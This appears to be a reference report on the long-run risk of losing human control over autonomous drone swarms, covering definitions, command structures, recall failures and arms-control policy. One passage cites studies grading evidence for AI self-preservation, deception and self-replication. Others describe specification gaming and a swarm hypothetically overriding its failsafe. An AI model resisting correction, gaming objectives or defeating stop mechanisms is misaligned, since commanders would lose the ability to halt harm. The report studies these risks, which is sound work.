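# Loss of human control over increasingly autonomous unmanned systems as a long-run risk

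## The claim and the terms it depends on

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no person aboard, such as an aerial drone, a robot on wheels or tracks, a boat or a submarine. A remote pilot, software or both may steer it. Armies, farmers and rescue services already use such vehicles. Engineers also build cooperating unmanned systems, which are groups of these vehicles that exchange data and divide a task. Some engineers, military scholars and arms-control writers argue that as software makes more of the decisions, people could lose control of the machines, which could cause grave harm.

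*Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) claims in a single sentence that, in the long run, the growing intelligence and autonomy of cooperating systems bring "a risk beyond human control", which may harm people. Most of the article, published in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal *Strategic Study of CAE*, is a plan for developing the technology securely in China, for the army as much as for industry.

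The paper also does not treat the danger as close. It calls harm from independently thinking machines "only a distant assumption" with the technology of 2021, and gives far more room to more immediate problems. Driverless vehicles crash, and workers lose their jobs to robots. Extremists and criminal gangs can misuse the machines because operating them takes little skill. In war, a technical failure or a misjudgment can kill the wrong people. An attacker who breaks into a group's communications may also take command of the machines, which the paper ranks above data theft because the machines can act on the world. A hijacking differs from the long-run worry because a human, the attacker, still controls the machines.

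Shi and colleagues propose encryption and two-way identity checks between vehicles and headquarters to counter hijacking. For group decisions that break down under attack, they propose adding imaginary enemies to the training. For the long-run risk, they instead want developers to teach learning systems cooperation and altruism early on, and to build in ethical standards, so that the systems acquire some capacity for moral judgment. They don't specify the technical means. They also expect future groups to learn and upgrade themselves independently, and call the direction of that evolution a new security challenge. This is in tension with their remedy, because a system that keeps learning could unlearn its early lessons.

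The article explains little about how control would be lost in the long run. It refers to "independent thinking" and later to "independent consciousness", neither of which an engineer could measure. The fuller argument for the risk assumes neither, because it rests on numbers, speed and delegation, but it does depend on some terms that people use in several senses.

### Autonomy, loops and autonomous weapons

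Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person's input. Designers and commanders set it function by function, so a drone has no single level of autonomy. In an armed drone, software may hold altitude, follow the route and avoid obstacles, while a person watches the camera feed and decides whether to fire. In an example from *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance flight find enemy positions, and their overseers then switch them to a mode that also strikes. The switch changes only what the drones are permitted to do.

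Turkey drew the same distinction in September 2026 at the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. It said it read the draft text as allowing autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a person had authorized beforehand. According to an automatic UN transcript, Turkey added that control need not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Writers usually describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval for each action. A human on the loop can only watch and veto, and a human out of the loop has no role once the system is launched. The person's role can also differ between functions of one vehicle. A drone may navigate with nobody in the loop but still need a person's approval to shoot.

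Much of a crew's control over a weapon, or lack of it, is settled before the first target appears, and the labels leave this out because they describe only the moment of firing. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, compares two American air-defence systems. The crew of the naval system Aegis must insert a physical key before a missile can fire, and commanders write a doctrine for each new mission that limits how the system may operate. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose among pre-programmed modes on a display and have much less freedom to fit the system to the mission. Verbruggen cites the view that Aegis reflects the intent of the mission's commander, whereas Patriot reflects the intent of its designers and testers.

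Most governments and campaigners define an autonomous weapon in roughly the same way, as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department's version expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood point out that this definition is very broad. It covers missiles that home in on radar, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines, and some of these weapons are decades old. Britain's defence ministry long used a much narrower definition, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This allowed it to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Anyone weighing evidence about "autonomous weapons" needs to know which definition it uses, because recalling a landmine and recalling a group of learning drones are almost entirely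 different problems.

On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group adopted a definition of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country led the talks, said 128 countries supported it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition covers any "combination" of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The group's chair stressed that whether a weapon qualifies depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended.

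The wording fits groups of machines better than older definitions did, but it can leave unclear which machines make up the weapon. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, considers a network of sensors, computers and weapons in which one node may spot a target, another confirm it and another fire. These roles may change with circumstances. The combination that counts as the weapon can therefore change too, and it may be impossible to determine in advance. With cooperating drones, the autonomous weapon may be the group, even if no vehicle in it would qualify alone.

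Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand, direct and be able to stop a system's use of force. There is little agreement beyond that. Verbruggen found that scholars use the phrase to mean a person's place in the loop, the stages of targeting at which people can intervene, a legal device that keeps someone responsible, or a design principle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses what must happen before use, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats predictable and reliable functions, and tests in realistic and varied conditions, as essential to making control meaningful. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for binding rules, names users' functional understanding of the system as a key component.

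ThePrint reported that the draft before the UN group in March 2026 used a more flexible phrase, "context appropriate human judgment and control". Whether any such standard will ever bind states is a separate question. The latest agreement leaves it open while talks continue towards 2028, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

### Four ways to coordinate a group

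US civil rules for small drones limit each person to flying one at a time unless they obtain a waiver, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has described at least one operator per vehicle as the military starting point. *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising teams of aircraft, explains that this arrangement breaks down as teams grow because a person who gives orders one after another cannot keep choosing routes, preventing collisions, assigning objectives and restoring radio links for many aircraft at once.

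DARPA's CODE program put one mission commander in charge of several cooperating aircraft, and some of its trials ran without communications or GPS. Its OFFSET program considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. In such designs, the person sets the aim and the limits, deals with exceptions and gives authorizations, while the vehicles handle whatever cannot wait for the person.

A swarm is a large group of cooperating unmanned systems that do at least part of the coordination themselves. If twenty pilots each aim a drone at the same warship, the drones are not a swarm by this definition. Verbruggen suggests the term "proto-swarm" for attacks with no internal coordination. Where to draw the boundary is partly a matter of preference. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) counts a group as one swarm only if its members are similar, whereas Verbruggen allows mixtures, including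 a crewed aircraft among drones.

Verbruggen distinguishes four structures for such groups, which differ in what an operator can command. Suppose forty drones are searching a forest for a lost walker. Under central command, one planner, perhaps a lead drone, assigns each of the others a strip of forest. The operator can redirect any drone through the planner and can predict fairly well what the group will do. But the whole group depends on the planner, and orders spread slowly.

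Layered command splits the planner's job. The top planner assigns districts to squad leaders, which divide them among their drones. An operator can give the top planner a new goal or deal with one squad and leave the rest alone. But reports from the drones take time to pass up through the layers, so the operator's picture of the forest is always somewhat out of date.

Voting among the drones replaces the planner. The drones exchange messages until they settle on a plan, either by a vote or by an auction in which each drone bids for strips according to, say, its distance and remaining battery. The operator still chooses the task, and can adjust how the drones vote by changing settings that engineers call a drone's "personality", but no longer chooses which drone goes where. Verbruggen reports from the engineering literature that people also find it hard to see an agreement forming among the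 machines, so they cannot easily tell how far the group has got.

With simple local rules, there is not even a shared plan. Each drone responds to those around it, and the search pattern is what results. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes the loop that runs in each machine of a typical distributed swarm:

1. The drone reads its sensors to find its own position and speed.
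2. It exchanges these figures with other members by radio.
3. It computes the differences, such as its distance from another drone and their relative speed.
4. It works out its own next movement from those differences and its goals.

The movement command is a weighted blend of three sub-commands, each serving one goal, and the weights change with the situation. For example, an obstacle on the path raises the weights on reaching the destination and on avoiding the obstacle. The shape of the group is emergent behaviour, a pattern that comes from the members' interactions and is not written into any single member's program.

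Verbruggen describes four ways an operator can influence such a group. The first, which Verbruggen expected to be the usual method on the battlefield, is to switch between ready-made packages of algorithms, or "playbooks". The second is to change a parameter such as the minimum distance between drones. The third is to steer one drone by hand and let others react to it. The fourth is to place virtual objects in the drones' map. These can be markers showing that an area needs no more searching, or a simulated predator that drives the drones away.

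Operators control a swarm mostly indirectly. The swarm exists only as its members, so an operator can't give the swarm as a whole an order such as "search further east". Instead, the operator changes something about the members or their surroundings and waits for the group's behavior to change. Programmers develop even a playbook through long trial and error, adjusting the rules for individual members until the group does roughly what they want. Verbruggen also cites researchers who think it might be hard to abort a mission once an emergent swarm behaves dangerously.

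Real designs mix these structures. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* sees the most promise in designs that combine local rules with guidance from above, as when a sheepdog guides a flock. *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (2025) proposes that a language model monitor a disaster-response mission and switch the group between central, layered and "holonic" control, in which each unit is both self-contained and part of a larger one. A person sets the objectives and receives live feedback. The commands that work best could therefore change mid-flight, and the person would have to notice the change.

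All these methods assume that a swarm's members are addressable, meaning that somebody can program them or at least reach them with a message. Most research on steering swarms assumes this too, but *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) studies groups for which it fails, such as wild animals. Whoever wants to move a herd has to push it from outside. Drones that stopped accepting messages would also have to be pushed from outside, whichever of the four structures they had started with.

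### Temporary and lasting loss of control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveys how different fields use the term. In aviation, it can mean that a remote pilot cannot command an unmanned aircraft. In defence, it can mean that an adversary has gained control of a weapon, and in spaceflight, that a collision with debris has left a station uncontrollable. Writers on AI often mean something much graver. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), describes AI systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

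Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most of this literature never defines control in the first place. On their definition, control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and to reset them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
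- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the authors call requisite variety.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

Control also has levels, and people who lose it at a low level may keep it at a higher one. A rescue service that loses control of all forty of its drones can still send out people with dogs.

In a temporary loss of control, a system acts against its operators' intent until someone stops or destroys it, or it runs down. Verbruggen describes a case from swarm research in which a group of drones begins to break into clusters and the operator orders it to regroup. The drones respond slowly because they must first coordinate among themselves, so the operator repeats the order, which may break the group up further. It is often better to send nothing until the swarm has settled, which researchers call "neglect benevolence". In the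 terms of Chin and colleagues, the intervention part of the loop failed because the orders came at the wrong time, but the operator could still set goals. The problem would last at most until the batteries ran out.

In a lasting loss of control, people can no longer stop or redirect the systems without unacceptable losses. Any example has to be imaginary, such as armed drones that patrol a border and recharge at automatic stations. A fault in their identity checks makes them reject every genuine stop order as an enemy forgery, and they fire on anyone who approaches a station. The stations run on solar power, and the drones are so numerous that destroying them would kill more people than staying away. The drones need no consciousness or wish to rule for this to happen. The fault is in a safeguard, the kind of identity check that Shi and colleagues recommend against hijackers. The closest familiar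 case is a minefield whose maps have been lost. It stays armed and takes no orders, but mines do not move or recharge, and clearance teams can remove them one at a time.

How long a loss of control lasts is separate from how much harm it does. Stix and colleagues sort cases by both. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm and are fairly easy to contain, while "bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. Lasting loss, in the sense used for the border drones, is broader than strict loss because it could stay within one region or do almost no harm, like a dead space station in a remote orbit. A temporary loss could still kill a great many people in an hour.

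This bears on what the evidence can prove. The chance of a lasting loss is a product of two factors:

*P*(lasting loss) = *P*(a loss begins) × *P*(nobody can end it, given that it begins)

Incidents in which a drone flies off course or a swarm scatters are evidence about the first factor. They don't show that the second factor is large, because all of them ended, and if anything they are weak evidence that it is small. If 300 comparable losses of control had occurred and all had ended, a standard statistical rule would put the second factor below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

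The weak point there is the word "comparable". Today's losses of control end because batteries run flat, the machines are few, and nothing in them works against the people trying to stop them. A record made under those conditions is weak evidence about machines that recharge themselves, number in the hundreds of thousands or resist interference. Evidence for the claim about lasting loss has to show that the conditions that now end an episode would all fail at the same time.

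Some evidence on resistance exists, but it comes from software, not vehicles. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. It grades 19 studies of general-purpose AI for evidence of eight properties that would make such resistance possible, including self-preservation and strategic deception. The overall grade, "weakly plausible", reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. The two available studies on autonomous replication, the property that would matter most for outlasting a shutdown, had conflicting results.

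The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grades may already be too low for current systems. Uuk and colleagues also left out what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions under competitive pressure until they can no longer oversee them. This is a larger gap for unmanned systems, because an army that fields more drones than its soldiers can supervise would be losing control in this way.

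## Why control could shrink as autonomy and cooperation grow

Writers who worry about losing control of unmanned systems rarely give the whole argument. Military analysts concentrate on jamming and speed, AI safety researchers on machines that pursue a badly worded goal, and some arms-control writers on swarms that work out their own tactics. This report combines these concerns into its own five-step argument, and a writer who accepts one step may well reject another.

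1. Mass fielding: armed forces field large numbers of armed, networked unmanned systems.
2. Delegation: jamming, speed, numbers and rivalry lead them to remove human approval from individual attacks.
3. Divergence from intent: a group of these systems does something its commanders did not mean it to do.
4. Failure to stop it: people do not notice in time, or they notice and cannot stop it.
5. Persistence or irreversible harm: the systems keep going without human support, or they do the harm before they stop.

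Each step is conditional on the ones before it. The last step covers both a lasting loss of control and a temporary one that does grave harm.

### Mass fielding

Armed forces are openly working towards fielding unmanned systems in large numbers. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

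An army can afford to lose cheap machines, so it can send many of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes an earlier American program, Replicator, which aimed for thousands of autonomous drones by 2025 at a fraction of the cost of traditional aircraft. The survey also reports that China and Russia are targeting 2028 to 2030 for major military automation.

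Setting a target does not guarantee a fleet, though. The new command needs authorization from Congress, and a headquarters can open on time with few drones to command. The chain also needs machines that work together. Ten thousand drones with a pilot each would be dangerous, but one pilot's mistake would affect only one drone. Drones that work together are further off than drones in general. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, says only that drone swarms coordinated by AI "may not be far over the horizon".

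Still, drones that don't exchange messages can share a fault if they run the same software, so large numbers matter somewhat even without swarms.

### Delegation

Jamming gives armies the most immediate reason to reduce human control. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and an enemy who blocks that link can leave the drone without guidance just before it reaches its target. Manufacturers respond with what Wood and colleagues call "last mile" autonomy, in which software takes over the final part of the attack. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones, for example, sells a module that it says keeps the drone's aim precise after communication fails, even against a moving target.

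This delegates little to the software, since a person has already chosen the target or at least a narrow area. But a jammer with a longer range means the drone must operate autonomously for longer. If it loses contact fifty kilometres from the target, the target may have moved by the time the drone arrives, and the software would then have to search. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes operations without reliable communications as the expected use of lethal autonomous weapons.

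Speed is an older reason why human control could shrink. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counted at least 30 countries with missile and rocket defences that can fire without waiting for human approval. A crew watches and can intervene, but it could not approve every shot in time if dozens of rockets arrived together. Wood and colleagues expect similar pressure in air combat, where a commander directing several uncrewed aircraft may come to be seen as a "temporal bottleneck".

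Human control could also shrink as the number of machines grows, because one person can attend to only so many. Rivalry between countries makes restraint harder. Grey and Segerie argue that each country feels it must match the others' military AI, and that this race tempts them to cut corners on testing. Suppliers can also come under pressure. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

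Human approval can also remain a requirement but come to add almost no control. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. According to Scharre, the Patriot's software had misidentified the aircraft as a missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed, and the operator, whose approval the Patriot needed before it could fire, accepted the software's identification. An Army investigation later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

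Commanders want obedient weapons, which is the best reason to doubt that delegation will go very far. They gain nothing from a drone that attacks their own troops or starts a battle they did not order. Scharre also doubts that attacks without human approval are often necessary. Jam-resistant radio still works over short distances, so a person in a nearby aircraft could approve targets for drones flying ahead. This would delay the attack very little because the person would not have to steer the missile.

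American officials say much the same. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS article, quotes one as saying that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The written policy, Directive 3000.09, is looser, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

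Armies want weapons that obey them, which will probably slow delegation and gives them a reason to test their weapons hard. But they also want weapons that work under jamming. Drones that stop whenever they lose contact are perfectly obedient, but an enemy with a good jammer can stop all of them.

### Divergence from intent

A group of unmanned systems can depart from its commanders' intent in at least four ways, the most dramatic of which involves emergent behaviour. Klare, an emeritus professor of peace and world security studies, makes the case for this possibility in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* In Klare's example, a commander orders a swarm to destroy every enemy radar and anti-aircraft battery within a given area but does not specify how. The members exchange data and settle on tactics that no commander foresaw.

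Some of the drones' tactics might be brilliant, but Klare argues that others might escalate a conflict unintentionally, such as by destroying communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Designers would presumably program the drones to return to base if they lost contact with their supervisors, but Klare suspects that the drones' "group-mind" might override this rule and act on its own. It might then fight beyond its set limits or fire on friendly forces. In its most extreme form, the argument is that humanity's existence is at risk.

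Klare is right that swarms can show emergent behaviour. But by the definition Klare quotes, this means only that larger patterns arise from smaller parts that lack them. That gives no reason to expect the pattern to have a goal, let alone one opposed to the commander's. Klare offers no example of a swarm overriding a failsafe.

The most authoritative source in Klare's essay is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in its 2021 report of "untested complexities of interaction" between AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. Klare adds in brackets that this means emergent behaviour. The warning could apply at least as well to two sides' weapons reacting to each other, an escalation problem that doesn't require a group mind.

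Whether a swarm could override a return-to-base rule depends on how designers implement the rule, which the essay doesn't specify. If they make "go home" one of the weighted sub-commands that jointly steer each drone, a strong pull towards a nearby radar could outweigh it, and the drone would keep fighting after losing contact. If they instead put the rule in a separate controller that overrides those sub-commands after ten minutes of radio silence, no message from a neighbouring drone can change the result. Klare's scenario could therefore arise from a design error, which testers could look for.

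A badly specified objective is a more ordinary cause of trouble. Grey and Segerie use the term "specification gaming" for systems that find unexpected ways to satisfy their instructions while violating the intention behind them. For example, a group of drones could be trained in simulation to maximize the time enemy radars spend switched off. Radar crews often switch off when they think an attack is near, so the drones might learn to circle and threaten without ever attacking. The radars would come back on when the drones left, and the mission would be wasted. A group whose objective was to keep a road clear of vehicles could do much more harm, because it might attack ambulances.

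Even a system with a well-chosen objective can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Scharre recounts how the computers on eight American F-22 fighters failed completely as the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everybody knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how it would interact with the software.

Exhaustive testing could not catch every such case. Scharre cites rigorous programs that cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. At those rates, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines, would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody would know in advance which ones could do harm.

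Software that learns from examples can also make mistakes very unlike human ones. Scharre describes early image classifiers that identified wavy lines and static as animals or objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Today's systems are far better, but a weapon has to work in smoke and snow, and against people who are trying to fool it. Wood and colleagues point to the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile with software trained on more than 800,000 images. They calculate that the images would last less than ten hours if played as film. This is a crude measure, since well-chosen still images can carry more information than film, but it shows how little even 800,000 images may cover.

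Learning in the field makes testing harder still, because a system that updates itself is no longer the one that passed the tests. In a cooperating group, one drone can also spread its errors to the others. Suppose a drone destroys a water truck, its software wrongly records a hit on a missile launcher, and the drone shares the update. Within hours, the whole group could be attacking water trucks. Directive 3000.09 sensibly requires new tests after a change in how a system operates, including changes from machine learning. Followed strictly, this rule would prevent most learning during a battle, and an army whose enemy changed tactics every week would find it hard to follow.

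### Shared errors within a group

Engineers often try to guard against individual mistakes by making several machines agree. How well this works depends on whether the machines make their mistakes independently. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that three drones must all identify a vehicle as a tank before any of them may fire, and that each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false agreement is

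0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that the drones run the same model and see the vehicle from the same side in the same light. Whatever fools one of them will probably fool the other two. The chance of a false agreement can then approach one in a hundred, which is the error rate of a single drone, and the vote adds hardly any protection.

Even a small proportion of shared errors makes the vote much less reliable. If one error in ten comes from a cause that affects all three drones, the chance of a false agreement is about one in a thousand per decision. Over 100,000 such decisions, fully independent drones would have about a one-in-ten chance of producing a false agreement. Drones that share a tenth of their errors would produce about 100 false agreements, and drones that share all of them would produce about 1,000. These figures are also illustrative, and real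 error rates vary with the sensor, the weather and the enemy's efforts at disguise.

Scharre notes that human soldiers make terrible mistakes, but thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same one. Identical weapons can, because a flaw in one is probably present in all. When one event disables safeguards that seemed independent, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a single tsunami knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators because they stood on low ground.

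Designers can reduce the problem by mixing sensors, viewing angles and separately trained models. A person who judges the target independently adds another check, but that independence is easily lost. In the Tornado case, the operator relied on the machine's identification and so repeated its error.

Sceptics about divergence argue, with good reason, that a group of drones behaving unexpectedly has usually malfunctioned rather than pursued a goal of its own. Drones collide, scatter or circle until their batteries run out. For a group to carry out a sustained attack that nobody wanted, its navigation, communication, targeting and coordination must all work while only its goal is wrong. There are far more ways for a complicated machine to be useless than to be competently harmful. Careful organizations can make both kinds of failure rarer. Scharre notes that the US Navy lost 16 submarines to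 non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and has lost none certified under the safety program it began in 1963. However, Scharre doubts that every branch of every military could keep to such standards for autonomous weapons.

This point is a strong objection to Klare's rebellious swarm scenario, but a much weaker one to the possibility of a shared identification error. A swarm that mistakes other vehicles for tanks may otherwise work exactly as designed, and carry out a coherent and skilful attack on the wrong people without rebelling. If divergence ever leads to disaster, the cause will more likely be an error of this kind than a new purpose formed by the machines.

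### Failure to stop it

According to Scharre, to control a system that acts without continuous supervision, people must be able to predict what it will do, including where it will fail, and correct it when it fails. The harm a failure causes depends largely on how long it lasts before people correct it.

Noticing a problem can take up much of that time. An operator who expects a swarm to work out its own tactics cannot easily tell a clever manoeuvre from a fault. Wood and colleagues warn that the "reasoning" of swarms may be fully alien to people, which would make it hard to oversee during a mission or review afterwards. Trained staff can struggle to understand even fixed machinery. Scharre recounts that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators faced some 2,000 alarms and took two hours and twenty minutes to find a valve that had stuck open.

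People can also undo their own precautions. After the Tornado's destruction in 2003, Patriot crews kept their systems on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and the operator switched the system to "ready". The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. It fired, and its missile hit a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot.

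Once people notice a problem, they have to get a stop order through. The order must reach each drone, pass its identity check and outrank whatever the drone is doing. Many features that help a swarm survive in combat make one of these harder:

- A swarm without a central planner has no leader for the enemy to destroy. It also has no single machine to which a commander can give the order.
- Drones that carry on through radio silence can keep fighting under jamming. They also carry on when jamming has blocked an order to stop.
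- Strict identity checks keep out forged commands but, as with the imaginary border drones, can keep out genuine ones too.
- Survivors that take over the tasks of lost members keep the mission going. If half the group obeys a recall, the other half may treat the departed drones as casualties and take over their targets.

To see how these features combine, suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of 200 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving a stop order. On average, ten would miss it. In a group built to reassign tasks, those ten would divide the remaining targets among themselves. Repeating the order may not reach them, because an obstacle such as a ridge or a jammer probably blocked the first transmission and is likely to block the second and third. The failures are shared, as with the three drones that voted. If each transmission instead had an independent 95 percent chance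 of reaching each drone, three attempts would reach all 200 almost every time.

A resilient network can also help operators recall drones. Drones that relay each other's messages can pass a stop order to drones that headquarters cannot reach directly, such as those behind a ridge. How well this works depends largely on whether the designers took as much care with relaying stop orders as with relaying mission instructions.

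People also choose what a drone does when it loses contact. Scharre describes three possible settings for an armed vehicle. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets of its own choosing. A lost link matters most to the commander under the fail-deadly setting, which is also the one an enemy with a jammer would least like to face.

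Recall can already be a problem for weapons without any swarm behaviour. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for a radar to crash into. Scharre observes that operators can decline to launch more Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air. This supports the claim that recall can fail, but the evidence comes from single weapons that are each destroyed when they hit their one target. The claim that swarms would be harder to recall is still an inference from how engineers build them.

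The strongest objection to this step is that a weapon that stops by itself needs no stop order. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or seek further input from an operator. With a timer, a weapon that loses radio contact still stops. Designers can go further and make each drone disarm unless it receives fresh permission every few minutes. Wood and colleagues note that the more constrained autonomous weapons already work within preset limits and do not roam vast areas searching for targets.

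A time limit is harder to disrupt than an area limit because a clock needs no outside signal, while a drone must know where it is to respect a boundary, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation. Neither limit prevents harm inside the permitted time and area. The directive also sets no maximum for either, so a commander can authorize a week-long patrol of an entire sea. Requiring frequent permission signals lets the enemy disarm the group by jamming them.

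The rule's status is also now uncertain. The text with the time-and-area requirement dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with keeping weapons "geographically delimited in use" and open to termination. He asked what would protect troops and allies if a new version sped up fielding or shortened testing. A rewrite could keep these limits, but that can't be confirmed without reading the new text.

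Even the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* binds only one country's military and excludes mines and unarmed platforms. The directive would cover an armed drone but not an unarmed scout that passed the drone a false target.

Bounded missions are still the best answer to this step because they work even if nobody understands what the swarm is doing. They fail only if armies set loose limits or if the mechanism that enforces the limits shares a fault with the rest of the system.

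### Persistence or irreversible harm

Scharre calls the harm a failing system could do before somebody corrects it its damage potential. For weapons, this depends on how destructive each attack is, how fast attacks follow one another, how much ammunition the weapon carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. Militaries must then add up the potential of all weapons of the same type, since they may fail together. Leaving range aside, these factors fit into a rough formula:

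*D* = *N* × min(*m*, *r* × *t*) × *h*

Here *D* is the total harm, *N* the number of weapons with the fault, *m* the attacks each can make before it runs out of ammunition, *r* the attacks each makes per hour, *t* the hours until correction, and *h* the average harm per attack. The "min" selects the smaller of the two quantities because a weapon stops when somebody corrects it or when it runs out of ammunition, whichever comes first.

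Suppose a fleet has 500 drones that each carry four missiles and fire one every fifteen minutes. If they all develop the same fault, they will have made 1,000 wrong attacks by the time their commanders stop them after half an hour, or 2,000 if nobody stops them. Halving the number of drones, or the number of missiles each carries, would halve that maximum, however slow the commanders were.

Scharre compares four weapons that might carry the same radar-seeking device with the same fault:

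| Weapon | Time in the air | What the fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About four and a half minutes | Hit one wrong target near the intended one; the crew can hold back the next missile |
| Harpy | More than two and a half hours | Hit one wrong target anywhere in a wide area |
| Imaginary drone that asks for approval | Hours | Propose wrong targets, which a person can refuse one at a time |
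| Imaginary drone that needs no approval | 8 to 24 hours | Hit wrong targets until its ammunition runs out |

The device and the fault are the same in every row, but the potential harm changes with how long the weapon can search, how many targets it can hit, and whether it has to wait for human approval.

Rare faults can still matter if weapons encounter enough potential victims. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. Scharre reports that this was a small number relative to the opportunities for error, because 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. Batteries and aircraft encountered each other millions of times, and each encounter was a chance for error. A weapon that passed its tests with a 1 in 10,000 chance per encounter of attacking friendly forces might therefore look safe but still attack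 them hundreds of times in a major campaign.

In the actual case, people stopped the failure from spreading. Requiring human approval makes each attack in a series a separate decision, so one mistake is not automatically repeated fifty times. Scharre compares this to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. War, however, has no equivalent of the stock market regulators who can impose such a pause on everyone.

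All this supports the claim that a temporary loss of control could do grave and irreversible harm, but it gives little reason to think control could be lost permanently. In the most extreme case Scharre describes, the weapon attacks until it runs out of ammunition and is then no longer dangerous. Scharre's examples of catastrophe are mass killing of one's own troops, significant civilian casualties and unintended escalation in a crisis.

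Scharre does mention one way a failure could linger. A weapon that has stopped responding to commands can obstruct an army without firing a shot, because troops have to keep away from it, and several such weapons could form an accidental minefield. For the minefield to last for months, the machines would have to recharge, rearm and repair themselves without people. Today's armed drones depend on people for all three, so persistence is the least supported step in the argument.

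### Multiplying the steps

The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Someone who gives every step an 80 percent chance over, say, the next fifty years gets

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or 33 percent. Someone who gives every step 30 percent gets about 0.24 percent, which is some 135 times lower. Nobody has measured any of these chances, and the figures are illustrations only. They do show that two people who disagree moderately about each step can end up very far apart on the conclusion. They also show that a chain in which every step is "likely" can still have a conclusion that is more likely false than true.

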